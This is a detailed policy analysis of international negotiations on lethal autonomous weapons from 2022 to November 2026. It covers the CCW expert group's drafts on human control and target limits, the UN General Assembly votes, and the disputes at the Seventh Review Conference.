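The ten days did not go as planned. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), the group met on 7 March, switched to informal meetings from 9 to 11 March, and adopted its agenda only on 25 July, when the second session began. The report does not identify who delayed the agenda. Between the two sessions, the Brazilian chair, Flávio Soares Damico, held six days of informal meetings.

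In July the delegates discussed the proposals in plenary for two days at most and spent the rest of the week on the wording of their report. Eleven states, including Argentina, Kazakhstan and the Philippines, had submitted a draft Protocol VI. *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument* (2022) set out Chile and Mexico's ideas for a treaty. Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States had instead submitted a paper on principles and good practices.

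The group endorsed none of these. It concluded that a state is responsible for its internationally wrongful acts, including any that involve autonomous weapons, and that the people who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL, both of which were already law. It recommended almost the same mandate for the following year, except that the instruction to "consider" proposals became one to "intensify the consideration of" them.

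### The rise of the two-tier approach

Delegations made more progress on the structure of possible rules than their reports suggest. The 2013 campaign had asked for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but by 2021 a growing number of delegations preferred to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

Delegations disagreed about how to decide which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate. France and Germany proposed to sort them by degree of autonomy, prohibiting "fully" autonomous weapons and regulating "partially" autonomous ones. The Belgian chair put this into a draft, but several delegations doubted that anyone could draw that line, much as Sweden had in 2014. Most, including Austria and the United States, preferred to regulate how armed forces use a weapon. A Harpy has the same degree of autonomy on every flight, so only rules about use can treat a 30-minute flight over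 a desert differently from a six-hour flight over a populated province.

Bruun saw emerging agreement on that point and on a second, that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. States conceded little on the second point, because IHL already forbids the use of such weapons and the GGE had agreed as much in 2019. They remained divided over proposals to extend the prohibition to "inherently unpredictable" weapons and to those that nobody can use with meaningful human control.

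The ICRC's proposed limits on targets also met unexpected opposition. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland doubted that it was legally feasible to restrict autonomous weapons to military objects and rule out attacks on people. The Netherlands and Switzerland had both signed the joint statement against careless vetoes. The governments that opposed a particular rule were not always the ones that opposed a treaty.

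The two-tier approach also left open the legal form of the rules. The 2022 report lists an option "that prohibits and regulates on the basis of IHL" separately from a binding instrument. A government could therefore support two tiers without committing to a treaty, which probably helped the idea spread.

The report that the GGE adopted by consensus in May 2023 contained traces of both tiers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), states must not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law, and they should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and train the operators. The prohibition repeated what the group had agreed in 2019. The limits went further than the guiding principles and resembled those the ICRC wanted, but the summary gives no permitted targets and no maximum time or area, so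 a state could accept both the prohibition and the limits without giving up any weapon it had.

### What the 2023 mandate conceded

At their annual meeting in November 2023 the parties asked the GGE to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The earlier decisions had asked for less:

| Decision | Task |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss questions about the technology |
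| 2016 | Explore and agree on possible recommendations |
| 2019 | Also consider, clarify and possibly develop the legal and operational framework |
| 2021 | Consider proposals and elaborate possible measures |
| 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument |

The group had three years to complete its work, until the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. An article from CISS (2026), a research centre in Islamabad, called 2026 the final year for doing so.

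The phrase "without prejudging its nature" dealt with the American objection of 2021 by allowing the word "instrument" to return without implying a treaty. This was a large concession by the treaty's supporters, who would spend three years drafting with no assurance that the result would bind anyone. A government could help write the whole text, join the consensus on it and then refuse to turn it into a protocol, all without breaking its word. The mandate also covered "other possible measures", so a delegation could keep arguing for a code of conduct or a manual.

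The opponents also made a concession when they all agreed to work on a single text. In 2018 some delegations had wanted only to continue the discussion, and in early December 2021 Russia had still argued for renewing the old mandate unchanged. If the CCW later declined to adopt the text as law, other states could take the wording to a forum without a veto.

Leaving the legal form open also made the drafting harder. A government may accept a limit on the duration of attacks as good practice but reject it as a treaty obligation. Since nobody knew which the text would become, a cautious delegation had to examine each line as if it might be binding.

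## The General Assembly resolutions, 2023 to 2026

The United Nations General Assembly is the obvious forum without a veto. Austria and 43 other states raised the issue of autonomous weapons there in the autumn of 2023, shortly before the CCW's parties agreed to draft "elements of an instrument". The Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject each year from 2023 to 2025, but none of the three opened treaty talks. Its disarmament committee backed a fourth text in October 2026.

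### Why the sponsors went to New York

Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the Assembly. A resolution passes if a majority of the members voting yes or no support it, or two-thirds on important questions such as peace and security, so no government can block one alone.

More than 60 of those members do not belong to the CCW. One of them, Egypt, voted for the first resolution. Egypt's delegate said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

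The Assembly can also discuss more than the laws of war. Human Rights Watch (2024) listed concerns that it thought earlier talks had overlooked, including ethics, human rights law, the spread of the weapons and the risk that they make wars easier to start. Human rights law, unlike the CCW, also covers policing.

The General Assembly can launch treaty negotiations by vote, as it did for the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. But its resolutions do not bind states, and the United States or Russia could decline to join the resulting treaty.

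### Two votes on every text

The Assembly votes on a disarmament text twice. The First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, votes in late October or early November. The full Assembly, or plenary, votes weeks later, and only the second vote makes the text a resolution. The totals differ because some delegations miss one of the votes.

| Year | Committee (yes–no–abstaining) | Plenary (yes–no–abstaining) | Voted no in the plenary |
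|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Support for the resolutions was broad from the beginning and has hardly changed. In all six votes, between 90% and 93% of the states taking part voted yes. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a forum post, compared the 166 yes votes in the 2024 plenary with 152 the year before. But only 167 states voted in the 2023 plenary, which met on 22 December, compared with 184 in 2024. In the committee, support fell slightly between the same two years.

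### 2023: a report and a deadline

In resolution 78/241 the Assembly asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect the views of governments and others on autonomous weapons and report back by September 2024. It also put the subject on the next year's agenda. Although the request was modest, Russia and India voted against the resolution, and China and Israel abstained. The United States voted for it.

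Guterres had already gone further in July 2023, when he recommended that states agree by 2026 on a two-tier treaty. It would prohibit weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with IHL, and regulate other autonomous weapons. On 5 October he and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly appealed for new international law. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots quoted his request that states "conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument".

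In his 2024 report, the Secretary-General set out the views he had received, repeated the 2026 deadline for a binding instrument, and urged the GGE to complete its own work, if possible before the end of 2025. The GGE could complete its work by finishing a draft with no legal force, but a binding instrument went beyond its mandate, as its chair, Robert in den Bosch, later said.

### 2024: two days of consultations

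The second resolution, 79/62, went further than the first by calling for informal talks in New York in 2025. Klare reports in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that the talks were to cover the dangers of the weapons and possible controls, and to be open to member states and non-governmental organisations. Russia again voted no, and the United States again voted yes. India moved from no to an abstention, and China and Israel abstained as before.

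Campaigners welcomed the plan. Human Rights Watch (2024) described it as a new UN forum, and Stop Killer Robots stressed in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) that the talks would include all states for the first time.

The consultations took place over two days in May 2025 and had no power to adopt anything. Delegations from 96 states attended, about half the UN's membership. At least 70 of the 166 states that had voted to hold the talks did not attend. Small missions have many meetings to cover, so the absent states had not necessarily lost interest, but their absence suggests that voting yes required little commitment.

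The most direct argument against leaving Geneva came from the GGE's chair, In den Bosch, in his briefing to the New York meeting, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. He pointed out that the CCW, unlike some other weapons treaties, includes all the major military powers. He would rather take more time to reach a consensus "with everybody on board" than accept "a relatively quick fix that has only limited support among the military significant states". He also invited states outside the Convention to join it or attend the GGE as observers. He still saw a use for the New York talks, because they could cover subjects the GGE had neither the mandate nor the time to discuss.

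His argument is strong if the aim is to restrain the countries with the most advanced weapons, since they could ignore a treaty they had not joined. It is weaker if those countries will never agree to binding rules, because the extra time then only delays a treaty among the others. Such a treaty could still affect the holdouts through their allies and export markets.

### 2025: the United States changes its vote

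The third resolution, 80/57, asked for less than the second. It encouraged states "to conduct further exchanges" but set no date, place or format for them. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots regretted that the sponsors had not provided for another round of consultations and called their approach modest.

The Assembly directed its main request back to the CCW's parties in Geneva, calling on them to work towards completing the GGE's elements "with a view to future negotiations". The full text, in the United Nations' *Report of the First Committee* (2025), is also cautious on substance. The Assembly noted Guterres's calls for treaty negotiations but did not make the same call. It stressed "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force", which is looser than requiring human control. It also reaffirmed the existing ban on using weapons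 that cannot comply with IHL.

The United States nevertheless voted no in the plenary on 1 December 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists it among the six opponents. Israel also voted no, after two years of abstaining.

| State | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| Russia | No | No | No |
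| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | No | Abstained | Yes or did not vote |

India's position in 2025 is uncertain because it appears among neither the opponents nor the abstainers, and 16 members did not vote.

The United States switched its vote from yes to no between December 2024 and December 2025, a period in which Donald Trump returned to office, in January 2025. The American delegation's clearest explanation concerned a separate resolution on military AI, on which it also moved from yes to no. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reported that the delegation feared "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

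The same view probably influenced the vote on autonomous weapons, but it fits that resolution less well. The sponsors asked only that the CCW's parties finish a draft that American delegates were helping to write, and they proposed no new body or central control. The phrase "with a view to future negotiations" may have been a second reason for the vote. In 2021 the United States had objected even to the word "instrument" in the GGE's mandate.

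The change of president therefore seems to explain the new vote better than a change in the resolution does. It explains less about the American position on a treaty, because the United States also opposed one under earlier presidents.

### 2026: a vote before the Review Conference

On 25 August 2026, months before the Secretary-General's deadline and six days before the GGE's last session began, Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their joint appeal. "We are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line," they warned, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Spoljaric again called for a legally binding instrument.

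The GGE adopted its elements on 4 September, and the First Committee took up the sponsors' fourth text a few weeks later. The text received 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The vote probably took place on 30 October, the only day that month the committee had scheduled for voting on drafts. The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November.

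The 163 should be compared with the committee's 156 in 2025, an increase of seven. Comparing it with the plenary's 164 would misleadingly suggest a small decline. The total does not show whether the United States voted no again, though a different vote would be surprising. On the conference's opening day, Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Washington was likely to oppose negotiations on a binding treaty.

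It is unclear whether the plenary had voted on the 2026 text by 5 December. It voted on 1 or 2 December in 2024 and 2025, but not until 22 December in 2023.

By then Guterres had reduced his request. In 2023 he had wanted governments to finish a treaty by 2026, but his video message to the Review Conference urged them only to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

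### Could the Assembly open treaty talks?

A yes vote on these resolutions is weak evidence that a government wants a treaty. The United States voted yes twice while opposing one. The campaign Stop Killer Robots, cited by Edwards, counted 130 countries in favor of a legally binding instrument in November 2026 and only about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. The committee's text had attracted at least 33 more supporters a few weeks earlier. Only a little over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft. The campaign has an interest in counting generously, so firm support may be lower than 130.

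Even so, 130 governments are slightly more than two-thirds of the UN's membership. If they all voted to open negotiations in the Assembly, they would win, whatever Russia or the United States did. From 2023 to 2025, the sponsors put no such proposal to a vote. They asked for a report, then two days of talks, then progress in Geneva.

The veto explains why the CCW did not open negotiations, but not the General Assembly's restraint. Many of the 130 may share den Bosch's view that a treaty is worth little without the main military powers. Or some may support a treaty in speeches but be unwilling to vote to bypass the CCW against American or Russian wishes. The voting record cannot distinguish between these explanations because no government has had to choose whether to bypass the CCW.

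The voting record is more informative about which states might stay outside a treaty. In 2025 the United States and Russia voted against a mild, non-binding text, and China abstained. These three countries have the largest military budgets. Israel and Türkiye, which both export armed drones, also did not vote yes, nor did Poland, which borders both Ukraine and Russia. Britain and France neither opposed the text nor abstained, but supporting a request to finish a draft would not oblige them to join a treaty that their American ally rejected.

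## The draft text on human control, 2024 to September 2026

While the General Assembly voted in New York, the GGE in Geneva worked on a single draft, which delegates called the rolling text. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly circulated a version, heard objections and revised it. Several states reopened parts of the draft, which any state could do until the last evening because no passage was final until the whole text was agreed.

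The passage on human control became weaker. The November 2024 draft would have banned weapons that operate without human control. By September 2026, that ban had become a statement that countries need control and human judgement to comply with the law.

### From a ban to a need

| Draft | Human control |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | A ban on weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement |
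| May 2025 | Still "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure compliance with international law |
| June and July 2026 | "Human judgement and control" are needed, but not constant direct control |
| 1 September 2026 | "Control and human judgement" are needed, and people may exercise control "directly or indirectly" |
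| 4 September 2026 | Still "control and human judgement" |

The ban appears in Digital Watch's summary of the draft of 8 November 2024. By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) treated human control as a means of complying with international humanitarian law (IHL). The difference matters if an army loses control of a weapon that then happens to hit only lawful targets. The state would have broken a rule under the ban, but arguably not under the December text, because the attack still complied with IHL.

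The term "context-appropriate" also caused difficulty. The chair wrote a background paper on it, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), and delegates were still debating its meaning in September 2025. In 2026 he removed the term from the central phrase. A separate sentence now expressed much the same idea, making the necessary control depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics.

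In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that called the draft text a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The number had passed 70 by the last day of the final session. The demand had also become more specific, with Bangladesh describing a joint statement of 31 August 2026 as a call for immediate negotiations on a *legally binding* instrument.

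These declarations put pressure on the states that did not want a treaty, but they probably also weakened the bargaining position of the governments that made them. A government that has called an imperfect text sufficient cannot easily threaten to reject a slightly worse one, and the sceptics had made no such declaration.

### What the ICRC wanted to keep and add

In June 2026 the chair issued a new rolling text, and in July he put it into a draft of the final report. The ICRC's working paper of August called that draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. It asked the parties to preserve four parts:

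- the description of the weapons in paragraph 25;
- the prohibitions, including one on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires;
- the clause on human judgement and control, with its list of practical measures;
- the rules on testing, and on making weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The ICRC also wanted two additions, one of which was a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger. It found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also feared that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

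The other addition limited targets to military objectives by nature. The May 2025 draft contained this limit, but the December draft referred only to "military objects", a looser phrase that could cover a civilian bus while it carries soldiers. By July 2026 the restriction was gone altogether.

Neither addition succeeded. The chair left both out of the changes he presented on 3 September, and that day Stop Killer Robots listed a ban on anti-personnel weapons as something for future negotiations. The ICRC had somewhat more success defending the existing text, although the draft lost the word "explainable" and a paragraph on making and selling unlawful weapons.

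### The argument over word order

UNODA (2026) lists six drafts and sets of suggestions between December 2025 and 3 September 2026. The chair circulated one of them on 11 August, looking for compromises on the paragraphs that still divided the delegations. When the final session opened on 31 August, he told delegates they had the meeting room for only 30 more hours, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

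By the second day, the phrase "human judgement and control" had become "control and human judgement". A machine-generated transcript (United Nations, 2026) shows that delegates spent a whole afternoon on this phrase and the sentences around it.

Israel supported the new word order because the old phrase, read as a single concept, could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously while it operates. It held that people can also exercise judgement when they design a weapon, choose its settings and decide to activate it. Britain argued that human control is only one part of a wider set of controls, and that the law requires human judgement. Australia and Japan also accepted the new order.

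Pakistan objected that only "judgement" now had the word "human" in front of it, so the text could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. Sri Lanka feared that control would become a technical matter and that courts would find it harder to hold a commander responsible. China also preferred the old word order. Belgium considered even "human judgement and control" a retreat from the "meaningful human control" that it and many others had originally wanted.

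States disagreed more over the next sentence, which allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that an attack will comply with IHL. Israel wanted to delete the condition because it seemed to require a human decision for each use. Norway and Pakistan found it too weak because a commander could make the determination before launch and then have no means of acting on it.

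Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to put their judgement into effect "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this contradicted the idea of autonomy and was impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway answered that under this wording people would not need constant control, only the ability to apply a new judgement to the weapon at any moment when the law requires one.

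Suppose the commander of the loitering munition in the earlier example learns, an hour after launch, that refugees have stopped beside a radar in the search area. Under Ireland's wording, the commander would need some way to redirect the munition or call it off, while the chair's wording might require only an honest assessment before launch.

### Limits on targets, time and area

The list of practical measures came closest to operational rules. Under the December draft, states were to limit a weapon's types of target, the duration and geographical scope of its operation, and the "number of engagements" it could undertake by itself, but the draft set no figures for any of these limits.

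By 1 September, the draft text no longer included the limit on engagements. Denmark welcomed the change, while Egypt, Ireland, Nigeria, Norway, Portugal and the ICRC asked for the limit to be restored. Norway accepted that the broader term "scale" already covered the number of engagements, but thought an explicit limit was more useful because a weapon that needs new authorisation after a set number of strikes stays closer to what its commander intended. The limit would also have mattered more than any other provision for a drone that carries four missiles.

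China wanted to go further and remove the limits on scale, duration and area, leaving only the limit on types of target. It argued that armed forces can respect the principle of distinction in different ways on different battlefields. The United States proposed to keep the limits but tie them to reducing civilian harm, and to add measures for redirecting or cancelling an attack "to the extent feasible". It took the idea of feasibility partly from the CCW's protocol on mines.

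A more basic disagreement was whether states had to apply the measures at all. The ICRC insisted that each was necessary for every autonomous weapon, even if the details varied. Australia, Canada and Israel regarded them as tools that a commander might or might not need. The chair's solution was an introductory phrase that Norway welcomed as making the measures neither mandatory nor optional.

On 3 September the chair described one measure, apparently the one on limiting a weapon's effects, as essentially the wording of the GGE's 2023 report with some clarification, so after three years the group was roughly back to its earlier text on this point.

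### Late deletions

The chair circulated a revised draft on the morning of Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left. He had already made the largest cut himself, removing a paragraph from the December draft. It said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that some delegations, which he did not name, rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations, so he left the matter to possible negotiations.

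Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, Germany, Ireland and New Zealand were among the states that regretted the cut. Germany said for the record that it still considered the subject an integral part of any future negotiations. Without the paragraph, the draft restricted the use of unlawful weapons but had no specific rule against building and selling them.

That afternoon the delegates went through most of the draft paragraph by paragraph. The United Nations (2026) transcript shows who wanted to remove or soften what:

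| Passage | State | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| IHL applies "regardless of the technology used" | United States | Some rules, such as those on mines, depend on the technology |
| Use of certain weapons is "prohibited in all circumstances" | Russia | The style did not suit a report; "must not be used" would mean the same |
| Legal reviews in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of weapons | Türkiye | The phrase comes from Additional Protocol I, which Türkiye has not joined |
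| Weapons should be predictable, reliable and traceable | United States, Israel | The terms were problematic (US); their standards and link to IHL were unclear (Israel) |
| "Rules of engagement" as an example of guidance for troops | Russia | Russian forces use other documents |
| States must take the rules into account when designing weapons | Russia | Redundant |

These states disagreed among themselves. The chair had already removed the phrase about technology to address the American concern, but Russia wanted it back. The United States was willing to keep the requirement to design weapons with the rules in mind, or at least did not join Russia in opposing it that afternoon.

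The dispute over predictability mattered most in practice. Switzerland asked how a commander could estimate civilian harm without being able to predict what the weapon would do. In response to similar arguments, Türkiye said that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for a system that learns, and asked for a qualifier such as "reasonably". Pakistan agreed that perfect prediction was impossible but saw no way to hold anyone accountable if investigators could not trace what a weapon had done.

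Austria, which already regarded the text as a minimum, complained that "outright deletions raise great concern", particularly when they removed ideas that delegations had discussed several times. Stop Killer Robots criticised "last minute attempts to make fundamental changes" after years of compromise. It also noted that it would not be at the informal meeting that evening, where delegates were to negotiate the paragraphs on human control.

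In den Bosch defended the draft as something that 128 states could collectively accept, rather than a list of what each of them wanted. He conceded that nobody was perfectly satisfied, compared it to the imperfect laws that parliaments pass, and called it "perhaps only the end of the beginning". Norway thought he had found a "razor-thin landing zone", perhaps the only one available, but that the text hardly reflected the ambitions Norway had brought to the work.

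### "Must" and "should"

Delegates spent a lot of their last full day debating which verbs to use. The United States explained that it had accepted "must" only where a sentence reflected an existing legal obligation. For anything else it wanted a weaker term, such as "need to". Russia often preferred "are encouraged to".

| Subject | December 2025 | 3 and 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using weapons that cannot comply with IHL | "Prohibited in all circumstances" | Probably "must not" |
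| Making or transferring such weapons | States "shall refrain" | Removed |
| Practical measures for human control | States "should ensure" control through them | Probably no "must" |
| Legal reviews of weapons | "Should" | "Must", according to each state's own obligations |
| Mechanisms for dealing with incidents | "Must", including investigation and reporting | "Must" in dispute; investigation and reporting removed |

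The entries marked "probably" rest on a statement Türkiye made on the evening of 4 September. Türkiye named paragraphs 31 and 32, two of the prohibitions, among those that contained "must", which suggests that Russia's wording had prevailed. It did not name the paragraph with the control measures, but said its list was incomplete.

The wording on legal reviews moved in the opposite direction, from "should" to "must", but the stronger verb applied only to obligations that a state already had. A state that had not joined Additional Protocol I could accept the sentence and still argue that it had no duty to conduct reviews. The American test therefore limited new rules to recommendations, since only existing obligations could be mandatory.

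Some governments also tried to weaken provisions that were already optional because they used "should". The revised draft asked states to reduce bias in autonomous weapons "as feasible". Britain and Switzerland thought this gave states too much latitude, and Norway pointed out that the qualifier was unnecessary because the measure was only encouraged. The United States agreed to drop the words, provided that the older phrase "as far as possible" did not return.

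### Paragraph 25

Paragraph 25 determines which weapons the text covers. The adopted version defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results and without an operator intervening.

The draft differs from earlier versions mainly in two places. The June version required "functionally integrated" components, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), and it did not mention loss of life. Some delegations had wanted a reference to lethal force. A delegate from the University of Nottingham objected that IHL protects against damage to civilian property and injury to people as well as death, and gives none of these effects priority in deciding what counts as a weapon.

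On 4 September the chair read his understanding of the paragraph into the record at a formal meeting, according to the United Nations transcript. Under his reading, the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered and rejected proposals to use a system's primary function or intended purpose instead. A weapon that can kill remains within the definition even when its user fires it at an empty vehicle. A Phalanx gun, which is designed to stop missiles, would presumably qualify too, because in automatic mode it could hit an aircraft with a crew.

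The chair also explained that a person still chooses the target when personnel have themselves identified a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, so the weapon can fall outside the definition. If they give it only a category and let it find the objects, it is autonomous. The definition therefore covers a Harpy that searches for one type of radar, but probably not a missile that selects among three launchers its crew has already found.

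No delegation contradicted him when he invited comments. That gives his reading some weight, but paragraph 25 is still a working description that states may change.

Aurel Sari, a law professor at Exeter, calls the result a "mixed success" in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The requirement of functional integration had excluded equipment that helps a weapon but isn't necessary to it. His example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. Because the battery can fire without the data, the station did not count as part of the weapon under that requirement. The new wording makes it less clear which equipment counts.

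The problem is worse in a network, where one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and the closest launcher may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next. Sari argues that, since the test is capability, a component could count merely because it might contribute to an autonomous attack, and that a state might then have to review its legality under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The chair maintained that "operating together" meant the same as the older phrase and avoided terms that delegations understood differently.

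The change hardly matters for a Harpy, which carries its own sensor and warhead, but for a large drone network it could determine how much of an army's equipment the rules cover.

### Adoption, and Türkiye's reading of the text

The delegates still had work to do on Friday, so the chair suggested that they "stop the clock" and return at half past seven. The talks ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), although the official adoption date is the 4th. Human Rights Watch considered the final report "significantly watered down" but thought it still allowed for further action. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called it an important step.

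Before the break, Türkiye set out the terms on which it would join the consensus. It called the text a significant achievement and then listed what the text did not do:

- It created no new legal obligations and did not alter existing ones.
- Its references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL.
- It did not require constant direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use.
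- Wherever it contained "must", each state was bound only by the obligations it already had.

Türkiye accepted the text as a "technical reference" and restated its position that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one.

Türkiye's reading binds no other state, and the about 70 states that were ready to negotiate had joined the consensus for the opposite reason. Norway wanted the elements to provide a basis for an instrument, and Chile called them a starting point. But the report is hard to use as evidence that governments had accepted a new duty of human control, because at least one of them, Türkiye, had said explicitly before the adoption that it had not.

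### What an army would have to change

If the September text became binding unchanged, a well-organised army would fight much as it does now. It could not use weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects it cannot limit as the law requires, but IHL already forbids both. If it could show that the attack complied with IHL, it could still send a loitering munition over 2,500 square kilometres for six hours and program it to look for a particular model of truck, or for people.

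The more noticeable changes would be in software and preparation. The draft of 3 September made human authorisation a condition for any material change to a weapon's mission, so without it a munition could not extend its search area or start hunting a new type of radar. Türkiye held, however, that a munition could act freely within limits a person had approved in advance. The list of measures also included a way to deactivate the weapon. Armies that lacked these features would have to add them if states treated the list as mandatory.

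Before deployment, an army would have to test the weapon in realistic conditions, train its crews to understand the weapon's limits, and work to prevent bias in the system and excessive trust among its operators. This would mostly mean extra documentation for a country that already does these things, but it could mean considerable extra work for one that buys drones abroad and sends them straight to the front. However, many of these provisions contain "should", and they would not become obligations just by being included in a treaty.

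The draft text would give little clarity to the commander who learns of the refugees an hour after launch. Norway argued that IHL already requires constant care, and therefore a new assessment when circumstances change. If Norway is right, the commander must act on the news with or without a treaty. If the munition has no data link, the text does not make clear whether launching it was lawful.

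## The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties had to decide what to do with the text in the September report at the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November. The expert group's mandate ran only until the conference. Unless all 128 parties agreed on a new one, nobody in the CCW would be working on autonomous weapons.

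Few governments wanted to chair the meeting. A year earlier, the Eastern European states had given up their right to nominate its president, and that right passed to the Non-Aligned Movement. Reaching Critical Will was not surprised by this reluctance, because some states had used procedural objections to prevent debate at earlier meetings. The job eventually went to Julien Thöni of Switzerland, which belongs to neither group.

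### Four proposals

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the fastest route to a treaty. In October they proposed that an expert group negotiate a protocol over 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft to that year's annual meeting (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Their proposal did not list weapons to ban, but the negotiators would have built on the September elements.

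Magnus Løvold followed the conference more closely than any news agency, but he works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed a slower version of the seven countries' plan. His version, which Løvold described in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), allowed fifteen days of negotiation in 2027 and fifteen more in 2028, ending with a draft protocol. This would have given negotiators five more days but produced a result a year later. On 29 October, a day earlier than scheduled, the General Assembly's First Committee approved its own resolution with 163 votes.

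Either plan would have given the group a negotiating mandate. A weaker option was to let the group draft an instrument without deciding whether the result would be binding. The United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding text.

By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to the headline count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters put the number at around 100. Both figures are for support of binding rules in general, not of a particular timetable. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a "clear majority" backed a protocol by 2028 and a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. Support for the two weaker options is unclear.

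If all 98 states were parties to the Convention, they made up 77% of its members. The other 30 did not necessarily all oppose a treaty, since some may not have spoken. Reuters named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents.

### Russia and the observers

The first dispute was about when observers could speak. By long custom, they are allowed to. The European Union has attended as an observer since the first Review Conference in 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine.

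Russia had already made its demands the week before, at the annual meetings on the existing protocols on explosive remnants of war and on mines. It would accept the agenda and the rules of procedure only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day, and "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted an assurance that the whole slot would end if any party reported a breach. Both meetings closed without adopting an agenda, as Løvold reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026).

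His article quotes the replies from UN transcripts. Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU Council, objected that Russia's conditions amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers said. Germany and other EU members argued that the conditions would give a single delegation powers that belong to the meeting's president. Britain disliked the implication that observers had nothing to add. The United States also objected to the conditions.

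All 27 EU members are parties to the CCW and can condemn the war in their own names, so the conditions would not have stopped the criticism. Russia may have wanted to deny the EU a platform, to delay the weapons talks, or both. It had made similar demands in November 2024, when the annual meeting had to proceed informally, according to Varella. This suggests the dispute over observers was not just an excuse invented for this conference, though Russia may also have wanted delay.

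Russia repeated its objection on Monday and blocked the agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) described a conference in disarray on its opening day, and Reuters reported that the dispute forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Delegates did much of the drafting behind closed doors instead. An informal meeting cannot adopt a decision and normally leaves no public record, so little evidence shows who objected to which word. Most of it comes from Løvold and diplomats who spoke anonymously.

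### How the mandate changed

Løvold followed the wording from one draft to the next. His account gives this sequence:

| Time | Task proposed for the expert group |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
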